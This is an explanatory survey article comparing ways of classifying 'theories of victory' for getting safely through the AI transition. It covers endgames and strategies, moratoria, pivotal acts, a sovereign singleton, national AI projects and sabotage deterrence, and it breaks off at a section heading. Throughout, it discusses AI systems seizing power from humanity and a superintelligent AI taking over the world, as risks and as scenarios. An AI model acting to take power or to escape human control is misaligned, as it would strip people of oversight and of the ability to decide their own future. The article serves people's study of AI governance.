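# Taxonomies of Theories of Victory for the AI Transition

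## What counts as a theory of victory for AI

A theory of victory for AI describes a world in which advanced AI no longer threatens humanity's survival or future, and explains how people could bring it about. The phrase comes from military strategy, where it covers both the conditions for winning and the broad plan for reaching them. AI governance is the field concerned with the laws, norms and institutions around AI. Its researchers adopted the phrase because they had written a good deal about the disasters AI might cause but rather little about what it would mean to be safely past them.

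Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers use both terms, and many related ones, loosely. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI.

### The risks the plans address

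*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four dangers. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. The first danger is loss of control, in which AI systems take power from humanity in pursuit of goals nobody meant to give them. That would be a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The second is misuse, in which a malicious or careless group causes a catastrophe with AI's help, for instance with a biological weapon. The third is war between great powers, which could grow out of a race to build the technology because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The fourth is lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that nobody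 can reverse, such as a stable global dictatorship.

Other lists differ a little. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, lists three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is broader and also includes disruption of the labour market, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Theories of victory mostly leave such harms to ordinary politics, presumably because a society can recover from them.

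A plan can reduce one danger and increase another. Barnett and Scher rate a US government project to be the first to build advanced AI as low-risk for misuse, because a single guarded project limits how far the technology spreads, but high-risk for loss of control, war and lock-in. They favour a global halt, and a supporter of the project would score it differently. Even so, a plan that addresses only one of these four dangers is incomplete.

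### An endgame and a strategy

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, defined a theory of victory as an endgame, which is the end state alone, and a strategy, which describes how to get there. The endgame must be a state of existential security, in which existential risk from AI is negligible indefinitely, or for long enough that humanity can plan its future. The exit is the passage from the present period of high risk to that state.

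People can agree on the endgame and still disagree sharply about the strategy. Convergence uses the first arguments over the atomic bomb as its case study. Shortly after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell proposed an international authority with control of all uranium and the sole power to make atomic bombs. Under his plan, the United States would use its temporary monopoly to insist on disarmament everywhere else, and would fight "one or two wars" if it had to. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he rejected preventive war, partly because even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. He hoped instead that the Soviet bloc would come to accept an offer of federation during a period of armed peace.

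Convergence requires an endgame to be secure, meaning that its expected time to failure is several hundred or several thousand years, and to keep humanity's options open. A world dictatorship that permanently suppressed dangerous AI might meet the first requirement but would fail the second. An endgame doesn't have to describe a good future, because Convergence hopes a secure world would leave time for a "long reflection" on what relationship, if any, people want with AI.

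The strategy has to be plausible. Convergence's example of an implausible strategy is a campaign to persuade every major AI company to stop development immediately and voluntarily. The strategy also has to prescribe action, so that someone who accepts the theory knows what to do next.

Robustness is the hardest of the tests. The whole package should hold up across all plausible scenarios, where a scenario is one combination of values for unknowns such as how soon transformative AI arrives, how quickly it improves after that, and how difficult alignment is. An earlier Convergence Analysis post on scenario planning cites a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 such parameters, whose values combine into 15,116,544 scenarios.

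Probably no single course of action passes the test. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) compares three strategies and finds that the preferred one depends on the circumstances. Cooperative development does best when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Pursuing strategic advantage becomes more attractive when time is short or alignment is moderately hard, particularly if international cooperation looks unlikely. A global moratorium, an enforced ban on developing AI beyond a stated threshold, may become necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but the paper considers it the least viable of the three. Convergence allows for this variation by letting a theory of victory be a set of conditionals, each matching a scenario with an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. A theory in this form can pass the test, but someone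 then has to work out which scenario the world is in, early enough to act on the answer, and the difficulty of alignment in particular may only become clear late.

### Why the risk has to be negligible

Convergence defends the demand for negligible risk by arguing that an existential catastrophe happens only once, so any constant risk adds up to near-certainty given enough time. The demand might otherwise seem excessive, because societies live with many kinds of small yearly risks and manage them as they go.

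Let r be the chance of catastrophe in any one year, assumed to be the same every year and independent of what happened before. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − r, so the chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T, and the expected time to catastrophe is 1/r years. The yearly risks below are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Yearly risk | Expected time to failure | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
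|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 82% | 14% |
| 0.02% | 5,000 years | 98% | 82% |

At an annual risk of 1%, the chance of getting through a century safely is about 37%. At 0.2%, it is about 82%. The 0.2% row is a problem for Convergence's standard, because its expected time to failure of 500 years falls within "several hundreds" but still means a nearly one in five chance of failure each century. Few people would call that negligible. The standard therefore needs either an expected time to failure at the upper end of its range or a risk that keeps falling.

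The earlier Convergence post takes the second option and calls the property sustainability. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and shrinks by a twentieth every year. The yearly risks then sum to 20 percentage points over all future years, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 82%. But the risk must fall fast enough. If the risk in year T were 1% divided by T, it would fall every year, but the sum would still grow without limit, so an eventual catastrophe would still be certain.

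A level of annual risk that disqualifies an endgame can be tolerable in a temporary measure. By the same formula, a 1% annual risk amounts to a little under a 10% chance of disaster over ten years, which is terrible but perhaps acceptable if those years lead to a much safer world. Convergence accepts this reasoning and suggests that a tractable plan might come first, to allow time for a sustainable one.

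### Scenarios, policy goals and research agendas

Several kinds of document resemble theories of victory. Forecast scenarios come closest, because they also describe how events lead to an outcome. *The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is a well-developed set of five scenarios. It bases them mainly on two variables: whether AI capabilities grow fast or gradually, and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread across competitors. Each scenario has two alternative endings.

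One of the five scenarios, "Diplomacy", resembles a theory of victory but does not show how to reach the better of its two endings. Safety tests on an American model reveal hidden dangers, governments agree on a pause, and a second incident increases the pressure on them. In one ending, a global licensing regime has made AI safe and widely beneficial by 2032, though a few licensed firms corner the market. In the other, trust erodes and the cooperation stalls. Both endings follow from the same opening, and the cooperation depends on a frightening incident that no one planned. CFG wrote the scenarios so that policymakers could test policies against them. CFG's *AI preparedness* does this and identifies twenty policy options for Europe that perform well in all five.

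A policy goal is narrower than a theory of victory. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* uses "intermediate goal" for an aim that is specific and directly actionable. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is an example. It makes a trained model harder to steal, but it does not determine what the model's owner does with it or whether the world ends up safe.

Technical research agendas leave a different gap. Anthropic has said its research aims to develop better techniques for making AI systems safer and better ways of telling how safe they are. Such an agenda could succeed completely, and a rival developer could still ignore the results, or the owner of a perfectly obedient system could still use it to seize power. If safety turns out to be insoluble, Anthropic expects its research to help demonstrate this to others, but a theory of victory would also have to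 specify what they should do then.

### Luck and deterrence

Convergence rules out "getting lucky" as a strategy because it prescribes no action, even if it would lead to an excellent endgame. For example, AI development might hit an unforeseen technical barrier and stop permanently before producing anything dangerous. This would eliminate the risk and preserve humanity's options.

A theory of victory can still include luck as a condition. A plan can have a branch for the case where alignment proves easy, as long as that branch includes actions to take and another branch covers the case where alignment proves hard. CFG's "Plateau" scenario suggests why the other branch matters. In that scenario, AI progress stalls for lack of data, but in one of the two endings a final large training run breaks through the barrier, a rival openly releases a comparable model, and a wave of automated hacking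 begins, which leaves anyone who had relied on the plateau without a plan.

Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, prescribes a great deal and has decades of apparent success behind it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although hostile powers have faced each other with them since the first Soviet test in 1949. Convergence still denies that the world has reached existential security from nuclear weapons. Mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, works only as far as the nuclear powers act rationally, so it doesn't guarantee protection against a mad leader or a false alarm.

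The survival formula shows that the long peace is only weak evidence that deterrence is safe. If deterrence had a 1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the 77 years from 1949 to 2026 would still pass without a catastrophic failure about 46% of the time. With a yearly chance of 0.2%, they would do so about 86% of the time. The historical record therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one, and the risk is not negligible at either figure.

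This matters for AI because some strategists want to apply nuclear deterrence to it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes proposals that adapt nuclear ideas about stability between rivals. In the version that Barnett and Scher examine, countries hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher worry that this is stable only while rivals can observe each other's projects and are able to attack them. Both are probably possible as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they may not stay possible. A commenter on the post by Convergence Analysis raised another difference from the nuclear case, which is that a truce between AI powers would have to survive rapid improvement in the technology it was meant to contain. Deterrence of this kind looks like a temporary measure, which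 could be part of a theory of victory if somebody specified what it should lead to.

### What a taxonomy is for

Once plans are stated as endgame and strategy, they can be sorted, which helps, among other things, to find conflicts between them. Delaney and colleagues point out that a larger American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. Two groups that both describe themselves as working on AI safety could therefore spend their money undoing each other's work. Convergence calls this strategic incoherence and suspects that it can go unnoticed, since many organisations never state which theory they hold.

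Sorting theories of victory also shows which assumptions they share. Convergence discusses three: a moratorium, an "AI leviathan" that enforces safety, and defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies so that defense outpaces attack. If defensive acceleration requires countries to slow down offensive AI together, it faces the same difficulty as a moratorium, because each country gains by cheating. Evidence that such agreements fail would then count against both theories, though they seem far apart. Whether such agreements can hold is therefore a crux, a disputed question whose answer would change which plan a person prefers.

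Some policies would help under almost any theory of victory. Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in nearly all of the nine strategic visions they compare. Convergence suggests raising public awareness of AI risk as another candidate. People who cannot decide between theories can reasonably start with such policies. If these run out, Convergence thinks it may be better to commit to one theory, or to a few compatible ones, than to spread effort across plans that undercut each other.

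A taxonomy is useful to the extent that it divides plans where they disagree. Most of the disagreement is over three questions: who secures the exit from the AI transition (states, companies or AI systems themselves), which problem must be solved before a plan's other steps can work, and whether decisive power ends up in one centre or several (polarity).

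## Early classifications: success stories and strategic perspectives

Writers on AI safety began to classify successful outcomes several years before anyone systematically compared strategies for governing AI. Of three schemes from 2019 to 2022, one is based on the kind of AI system that leads to success, another on the number of AI systems in the world afterwards, and the third on the beliefs behind a plan.

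A scheme for comparing theories of victory needs mutually exclusive classes, or the same plan will fall into more than one. It also needs to separate outcomes, routes and beliefs.

### Wei Dai's five stories

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, noticed that researchers often described their goal as "safe and efficient AIs" but meant different things by it. He thought it would be clearer to ask for their "success stories", the scenarios in which their research helps bring about a good future. He described five that he had heard over the years and named each after the AI in it. Most of them involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's.

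The Sovereign Singleton is an autonomous, superhumanly intelligent AGI that takes over the world and optimises it according to some specification of human values. A singleton is a power with no rivals.

The Pivotal Tool answers questions or carries out assigned tasks. Its operators use it for a pivotal act, a limited step that decisively improves humanity's chances, such as disabling the computing hardware of every rival AGI project. The tool then stops and waits for instructions.

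The Corrigible Contender is an AGI that accepts correction (is "corrigible"), acts on the short-term preferences of one person or group, and has no long-term preferences of its own. It competes with AGIs that serve other users, and perhaps with some that serve nobody, for resources and eventually for influence over the future.

The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is a limited and relatively safe AI that cures diseases and solves scientific problems. Meanwhile, the world powers jointly hold back more dangerous systems, and researchers use the time to work out how to build a highly capable AGI safely.

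The Research Assistant helps a leading AGI project extend its lead. It may speed up the research directly or earn money for computing power and staff.

Dai compared the stories on seven dimensions, and he described his ratings of difficulty and of reliance on human safety as subjective.

| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Research Assistant |
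|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the AI | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of the AI safety problems | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Reliance on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability advantage needed over rivals | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Tolerates safety measures that reduce capability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
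| Only a few people have access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The table is most useful for judging a piece of research. For example, if an alignment technique works but makes an AI noticeably less capable, a project that is far ahead can still use it to build a Sovereign Singleton or a Pivotal Tool. The technique would not work for a Corrigible Contender, which has to keep up with rivals whose makers may have skipped it.

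"Reliance on human safety" confused readers the most. Dai worries that people can be unsafe too. AI might give them power faster than they can develop morally, or persuade them with wrong moral arguments.

One commenter wanted to lower the Corrigible Contender's rating on this dimension from high to medium. They also wanted the definition to refer to the user's short-term preferences on reflection, so that the AI would not simply do whatever its user asked. The AI would then depend on the user's present judgement less than a Pivotal Tool does, but more than a Sovereign Singleton does. The lower rating seems right under that definition, but the AI could misjudge what its user would want on reflection, so the change probably moves some of the risk from the human to the AI.

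Another commenter thought the Pivotal Tool's reliance on humans should be low, because competent and careful operators would use it to remove the danger. Someone replied that this was an estimate of how likely human failings are to cause trouble, not of how much the plan relies on humans. The reply is correct, because a plan can depend entirely on its operators even if they are dependable.

### Stepping stones among the stories

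The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver and the Research Assistant are intermediate steps, since neither story describes a world in which the risk has become negligible. Dai presents the first as something to deploy while safety research proceeds. If the research fails, or coordination breaks down before it succeeds, the world faces the same risk as before. He says a Research Assistant can help pave the way to one of the "more definitive" stories. A project with a longer lead has more time to make its AI safe, but it still has to decide what to build. The later essay *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* calls such milestones waystations, and its examples include a global pause and automated alignment researchers, which closely resemble these two stories.

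The Pivotal Tool is a borderline case because a pivotal act may hold off hostile superintelligence only for a while. Afterwards, the operators would own an extremely powerful and obedient AI that many governments would like to seize, and their unilateral act would have destabilised the world. The later essay *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* proposes that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many separate acts. This would be harder to coordinate but would probably involve less extreme risk-taking. Dai's scheme has no category for this alternative because the scheme names each story after a particular AI, and here institutions bring about the change.

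The five stories don't exclude one another. A project could use a Research Assistant to gain a lead, use that lead to build a Pivotal Tool, and eventually create a Sovereign Singleton. Dai left out a Sovereign Contender and a Corrigible Singleton because he considered them simple recombinations of the others. These two omitted stories show that his names combine two separate choices, whether the AI acts on its own judgement or under human direction and whether it has rivals. The properties in the rows of his table may therefore be a better basis for classification than the stories in its columns.

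A row can also depend on whose version of the story it describes. Dai credited the interim story to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, but the "yes" in the global coordination column describes Dai's own version. Shah replied that he regarded global coordination as a free variable. The world might not need much of it if a helpful, limited AI could compete with unsafe ones, but would need a great deal if powerful unaligned AI turned out to be easy to build.

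### Why one safe system is not enough

In the same year, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) took the existence of other AIs as its central problem. It distinguished local solutions, which make one particular AI safe, for example by aligning or confining it, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. Turchin et al. found that most published proposals were local.

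They argue that a local solution cannot determine the course of history by itself, because other teams may build AIs with different properties. The solution needs a way to spread. Governments might require every developer to use it, or the first AI built with it might become a singleton and prevent the creation of others.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose ten projects each have a 99% chance of building a safe system, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.99^10, or about 90%. With a hundred projects, it falls to about 37%. Turchin and colleagues estimated that the number of AI teams at the time was within an order of magnitude of 100, with about ten companies doing most of the research. Real projects copy one another's methods, so their outcomes would not be independent, but a very good safety record at one company would not remove the risk from the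 others.

They divide global solutions into four classes:

- **No AI.** Governments ban the technology, or something else prevents its creation.
- **One AI.** The first superintelligent AI, or a less capable system with global reach, prevents dangerous rivals from appearing.
- **Many AIs.** A network of AIs balance one another and jointly restrain any that goes rogue.
- **Humans inside AI.** People become part of the superintelligence, for instance through neural implants or by uploading their minds to computers.

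The classification is supposed to depend mainly on how many AI systems people eventually create. That works for the first three classes (none, one and many). But "Humans inside AI" describes what the AI is made of, and there could be one or many such systems.

As a result, the categories overlap. One proposal is to upload a single human mind, run it at high speed and have it prevent any other superintelligence from emerging. Turchin and colleagues list it under both "One AI" and "Humans inside AI". They list Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services under the same two categories, although it would achieve superintelligence through many narrow tools with no goals of their own. They also describe four versions of an "AI Nanny", a system that keeps the world under control while people work out how to build something better. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that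 enforces a ban on self-improving AI, so it is hard to distinguish from "No AI".

An earlier scheme by Daniel Dewey, which Turchin and colleagues summarise, also has four types: international coordination, a sovereign AI, a project empowered by AI, and some other decisive technological advantage. Dewey classifies outcomes by who or what stops dangerous AI, while Turchin and colleagues classify them mainly by how many AIs remain. Dewey's scheme is more useful for choosing a plan, because people can start to build an institution or a project but can't directly choose how many AIs will exist.

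### Grading outcomes separately

Turchin and colleagues also grade outcomes on a separate five-level scale. At the first and lowest level, at least one human survives, perhaps in a zoo. At the second, a group survives and may partly rebuild civilisation. At the third, the world avoids an AI catastrophe because it has no advanced AI. At the fourth, the world is much like the present but has the benefits of AI, and at the fifth, a superintelligence maximises human values. Turchin and colleagues consider the lowest two levels unacceptable.

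This is an improvement on Dai's stories, which include little about how good the resulting world would be. An earlier draft, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, called the four classes "levels", which suggests a ranking. The published paper uses "levels" only for outcomes, although "No AI" still appears in both lists, as a class of solution and as a level of safety.

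The paper mostly lists routes within each class. "No AI" includes treaties, war, overregulation and the possibility that advanced AI proves technically impossible. The last of these is a matter of luck, which Convergence Analysis later excluded from its definition of a strategy. Two plans in the same class can therefore have little in common except the number of AIs they end with.

Making the whole world safe can also have unacceptable consequences. Turchin and colleagues warn that a country building an AI to prevent all others might provoke a nuclear strike before it had finished. They reject "No AI" as well, because it would forgo the technology's benefits and the pressure to build AI is too strong. A UN agency could enforce a ban only if it were authorised to use force, and they think such an agency would amount to a world government.

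Comprehensive AI Services comes first in their list of approaches that could spread safely. Dai had left it out of his table, published the same year, because he found it hard to visualise as a success story and was not sure that any safety researchers were aiming for it.

### Strategic perspectives

Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, changed the unit of classification to the strategic perspective, a cluster of views that tend to go together. These include assumptions about the technology and what governance can achieve, a loose theory of victory, historical analogies, and recommendations for action. Maas listed fifteen perspectives, including a placeholder for anything he had not thought of, and summed up each in a slogan.

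In the "Pivotal Engineering" perspective, developers have only one chance to align the first AGI, and success is followed by a pivotal act. This is essentially Dai's Pivotal Tool plus the beliefs that would motivate someone to build one. People with the "Partisan" perspective support one developer in the race, so that it wins safely or in the service of good values. "Coalitional" thinkers prefer a joint programme that averts the race and shares the benefits. People with the "Containing" perspective aim to delay transformative AI or ensure that nobody ever builds it.

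Dai's table misses disagreements that matter a great deal in policy work. Maas lists three perspectives on regulation alone. The "Anticipatory" approach is to write policies now explicitly for future transformative AI. "Path-setting" means regulating today's AI in ways that set good precedents, and "Adaptation-enabling" means keeping new institutions flexible enough to change later. All three could lead to the same endgame, and Dai's only governance row covers whether a story assumes strong global coordination. Yet their supporters would act differently straight away. Those with the Anticipatory view would talk openly to policymakers about AGI, while some who favour Path-setting would avoid the subject.

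The scheme also covers people who have no success story. Some hold the "Exploratory" view that nobody yet knows enough to act safely, so research has to come first. Others are "Skeptical", for instance because they think transformative AI is impossible.

Maas is sorting beliefs, so two identical campaigns could belong in different categories. A reader asked him where to put a plan to give everyone an accurate picture of the risks from misaligned AI and trust them to act sensibly. Maas answered that it would be Anticipatory if the campaigners had a particular policy in mind. If they expected well-informed people to find the right policy themselves, it would be "Environment-shaping", his term for improving institutions and norms in general.

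A person can hold several of these perspectives at once, and Maas does not claim otherwise. One reader agreed with ten of them and preferred a list of levers, such as increasing the leading developer's lead time, that people should pull more or less all at once. Maas accepted that a portfolio makes sense under uncertainty but pointed out that some levers work against each other. For example, supporting one developer could undermine a joint programme.

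He tentatively favored a portfolio by default. He would switch to Anticipatory and Pivotal Engineering if transformative AI were very close and the chances of alignment were reasonably good, and to Containing if alignment had almost no chance of success. He thus treated the perspectives as options to choose between as the evidence changes, even though their definitions already include assumptions about what the evidence will show.

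Maas also arranged the perspectives by level of optimism about the technical problem and about governance. Another reader objected that although someone's perspective reveals a good deal about how optimistic they are, two equally optimistic people can reasonably favour different perspectives. Maas agreed to add a disclaimer. The two optimism scales are too coarse to explain why people choose different plans.

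His later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, offers a finer set of assumptions, called strategic parameters. Technical parameters include how AI will develop and how hard alignment is. Deployment parameters concern who is likely to build advanced AI first and how they will use it, and governance parameters concern when and how intervention can work. The review classifies research rather than plans, but it identifies disagreements over these parameters as the cruxes behind different approaches. Unlike the 2022 introduction, it makes deployment a separate category. Someone who expects a government project to build the first transformative AI will want a different plan from someone who expects a private company to build it, even if they agree about everything else.

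## Classifications of governance strategies since 2024

Since 2024, several groups have compared whole strategies for governing AI. Earlier schemes sorted AI systems, outcomes or beliefs, while the newer ones mostly sort what governments and companies would do, and several also rate the options. All the ratings are expert judgement, so the options each scheme compares and its starting assumptions matter.

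### Two lists from Convergence Analysis

Convergence Analysis produced two lists in 2024. The first has three theories of victory, which differ in what keeps the world safe in the end: a moratorium, an AI leviathan (which could be a single well-controlled AI system or an agency equipped with AI) and defensive acceleration.

Each theory has an obvious weakness. A moratorium would need more global coordination than the world has ever managed. A mistake in building a leviathan could be permanent, and Convergence admits that much about the idea is still vague. Defensive acceleration depends on companies building protective technology even when something else is more profitable, and on somebody predicting which technologies will help defenders more than attackers.

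The later list, by Martin and colleagues, classifies strategies, or what campaigners should push governments and companies to do now and over the next few years. In Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first. In a Global Moratorium, countries jointly slow or stop the development of the most capable AI. Cooperative Development relies on regulation and widely distributed defensive AI.

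The three strategies match the theories of victory imperfectly, though Martin and colleagues think the two align closely. Strategic Advantage resembles the leviathan, and Cooperative Development resembles defensive acceleration. But countries could also create a leviathan by voluntary agreement, which is not the goal of any of the three strategies. The moratorium among the theories of victory is an endgame that could last forever, while the moratorium strategy buys time for research and better defenses before development resumes. Martin and colleagues accept that any of their strategies could succeed and still fall short of existential security, so someone who adopts one still has to choose an endgame.

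### How Cooperative Development would work

Cooperative Development combines regulation with a technological lead. National and international rules would give trustworthy developers an advantage over careless or malicious ones. The trustworthy developers would use that advantage to build powerful, aligned AI and deploy it widely.

The deployed systems would then provide most of the protection. They would perform important economic tasks, leaving less room for dangerous AI to grow. They would also defend against physical attacks and attacks on information, and help ensure that other AI systems are aligned. The aim is for many aligned systems to protect the world together, rather than for a single system or government to run everything. Regulators would enforce transparency, promote alignment standards and try to stop developers from racing one another.

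Martin and colleagues count Anthropic among the supporters of this approach, along with Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who proposed defensive acceleration. They judge it the easiest of the three strategies to enact because governments had already started. By 2024, governments had introduced reporting requirements for AI developers, set up safety institutes in the United States and Britain, and held a series of international summits, but they had not formed partnerships with companies to develop defensive AI.

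That missing piece would provide most of the protection. Reporting rules may help a regulator identify good developers, but they don't produce defensive systems or persuade a hospital or a power company to install them. The early progress is therefore little evidence of whether the whole strategy is feasible. Rules that give some developers a lead also give the others a reason to race to catch up, although the strategy is supposed to reduce racing.

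The line between Cooperative Development and a moratorium is also blurred. Martin and colleagues class SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024, as a Cooperative Development policy, but add that it would have amounted to a moratorium if developers could not show that their models were safe. The same law could therefore belong to either strategy, depending on how hard alignment turned out to be.

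### The heat map

Martin and colleagues compare the strategies on a heat map with two axes. The first is the difficulty of alignment, which ranges from easy, where current techniques work all the way up to superintelligence, to impossible, where any superhuman system trained by deep learning seeks power no matter what its developers do. The second is the time until transformative AI, from about three years to more than thirty. They define transformative AI here as a system that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

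If there is enough time, the paper favors Cooperative Development at every level of alignment difficulty, because researchers may still make a breakthrough and people can use the benefits of AI in the meantime. Strategic Advantage becomes more attractive when transformative AI is less than about five years away and alignment is manageable, because a leading power could build safe AI first and use it to contain misuse by others. A moratorium does best when alignment is very hard and time is short or moderate, since winning the race matters little if nobody can control the AI. If transformative AI is extremely close, a moratorium becomes a serious option even when alignment is fairly easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse and upheaval.

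Martin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them. They call the second assumption unrealistic and adopt it only to isolate the effect of the two variables. The map therefore shows which way the variables should shift a reader's preference, and people with different initial preferences can end up with different strategies.

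For example, suppose someone expects Strategic Advantage to cause a major war and so scores it six points below Cooperative Development. Suppose also that short timelines and easy alignment add four points to Strategic Advantage (both numbers are invented). Under those conditions she should score it only two points lower, but she would still choose Cooperative Development, even though Strategic Advantage ranks first in that region of the map.

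Martin and colleagues leave two other variables off the map because they expect each to correlate with one of the axes. They expect fast takeoff, a rapid rise from modest to overwhelming AI capabilities, to go with short timelines. They also expect attackers to have a bigger advantage over defenders when alignment is hard, because reliable defensive AI is then difficult to build.

The second of these shortcuts is a problem because Martin and colleagues think an advantage for attackers strengthens the case for Strategic Advantage, while very hard alignment strengthens the case for a moratorium. The map also has no region for a world many people worry about, where alignment is easy but biological weapons are cheap to make and difficult to stop.

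### Two forecasts on the map

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects rapid progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued, AI would go from tasks that take a working day (8 hours) to tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) in about eight doublings, or roughly three years.

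The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median year for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among the forecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100.

These forecasts predict different milestones, and neither uses the definition behind the heat map. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Replacing an ordinary remote worker is probably easier, so the same experts might expect that milestone some years earlier. The three-year forecast may be too early, because an AI could complete year-long tasks of the kinds researchers can test and still fail at other remote work. The forecasts' rough positions on the map are about three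 years and a little over twenty.

| Difficulty of alignment | About 3 years away | More than 20 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if time is even shorter | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Cooperative Development, if there is enough time |

People who accept the short forecast need to decide how hard alignment is before they choose a strategy, because the answer could determine whether they join a race or try to stop it. People who accept the long forecast can choose without settling that question, so research on the difficulty of alignment is most valuable to those who accept the short one.

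Small changes in either forecast also matter. Martin and colleagues gave 2027, then about three years away, as their example of an extremely short timeline. Someone who now expects transformative AI in three years is in much the same position, close to the point where a moratorium becomes preferable to Strategic Advantage even if alignment is easy. If AI could replace remote workers by 2040, a decade before the experts' median for the harder milestone, it would arrive within the 5 to 20 years that Martin and colleagues call a moderate timeline. A moratorium would then be preferable after all if alignment were very hard.

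### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher sort by how governments respond to advanced AI. Their 2025 research agenda uses four scenarios to organise about 400 research questions:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, and at some point they use them.
- **US National Project.** The US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
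- **Light-Touch.** Private companies continue to lead, and governments intervene little.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Rival countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

The Off Switch is the ability to stop, and the Halt is the decision to do so. Barnett and Scher separate them because they think a Halt has too little political support at present. They argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want an Off Switch, since its monitoring would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They concede that a government could abuse an Off Switch, but hope that careful design and enforcement by many countries would reduce that danger. The Convergence strategies don't make this distinction; a government could build an Off Switch as part of Cooperative Development and never use it.

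The authors favour the Halt, which they consider the most credible way to avoid human extinction, and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". They speak for their team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not for the whole institute. Their ratings of the four dangers are based on their own analysis.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
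| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings the Halt is at least as good as every alternative on every danger, so it would come first however a reader weighted the dangers. Anyone who prefers another scenario has to dispute a rating or raise something outside the four columns. The most important omission is feasibility. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" beside the ratings as a drawback of a Halt, but the ratings don't take it into account, even though a Halt that half the world ignored would not be low-risk.

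Barnett and Scher's preference for the Halt also fits the heat map. They think aligning superintelligence may take decades and that dangerous AI could arrive in the 2020s, and Martin and colleagues favour a moratorium under those conditions. The two analyses therefore agree more than their tone suggests, and a reader who rejects the Halt will probably disagree with Barnett and Scher about alignment or timelines before politics.

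Barnett and Scher also draw a rough tree of how one scenario could turn into another. They start from something like Light-Touch but don't expect it to last, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their militaries and economies. That could lead to a US National Project. Either scenario could become a Threat of Sabotage if rivals became alarmed and the projects' security was poor enough. Countries would have to monitor each other's AI projects closely to keep the threat credible, and the resulting arrangement might eventually resemble an Off Switch.

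A Halt can follow from any of the other scenarios, or countries could agree to one directly. The National Project could instead end with the United States gaining a decisive strategic advantage and setting up an international regime under its own leadership. What comes after a Halt is largely open, but one possibility is a single international project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, that develops AI cautiously.

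The tree assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, which makes long routes look better than they are. If each dangerous stage carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, a route with one such stage before the Halt succeeds 90% of the time, but a route with three succeeds about 73% (0.9^3). Passing through a National Project and a sabotage standoff on the way to a Halt would be much riskier than going there directly, although both routes reach the same place on the tree.

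### Nine visions and their cruxes

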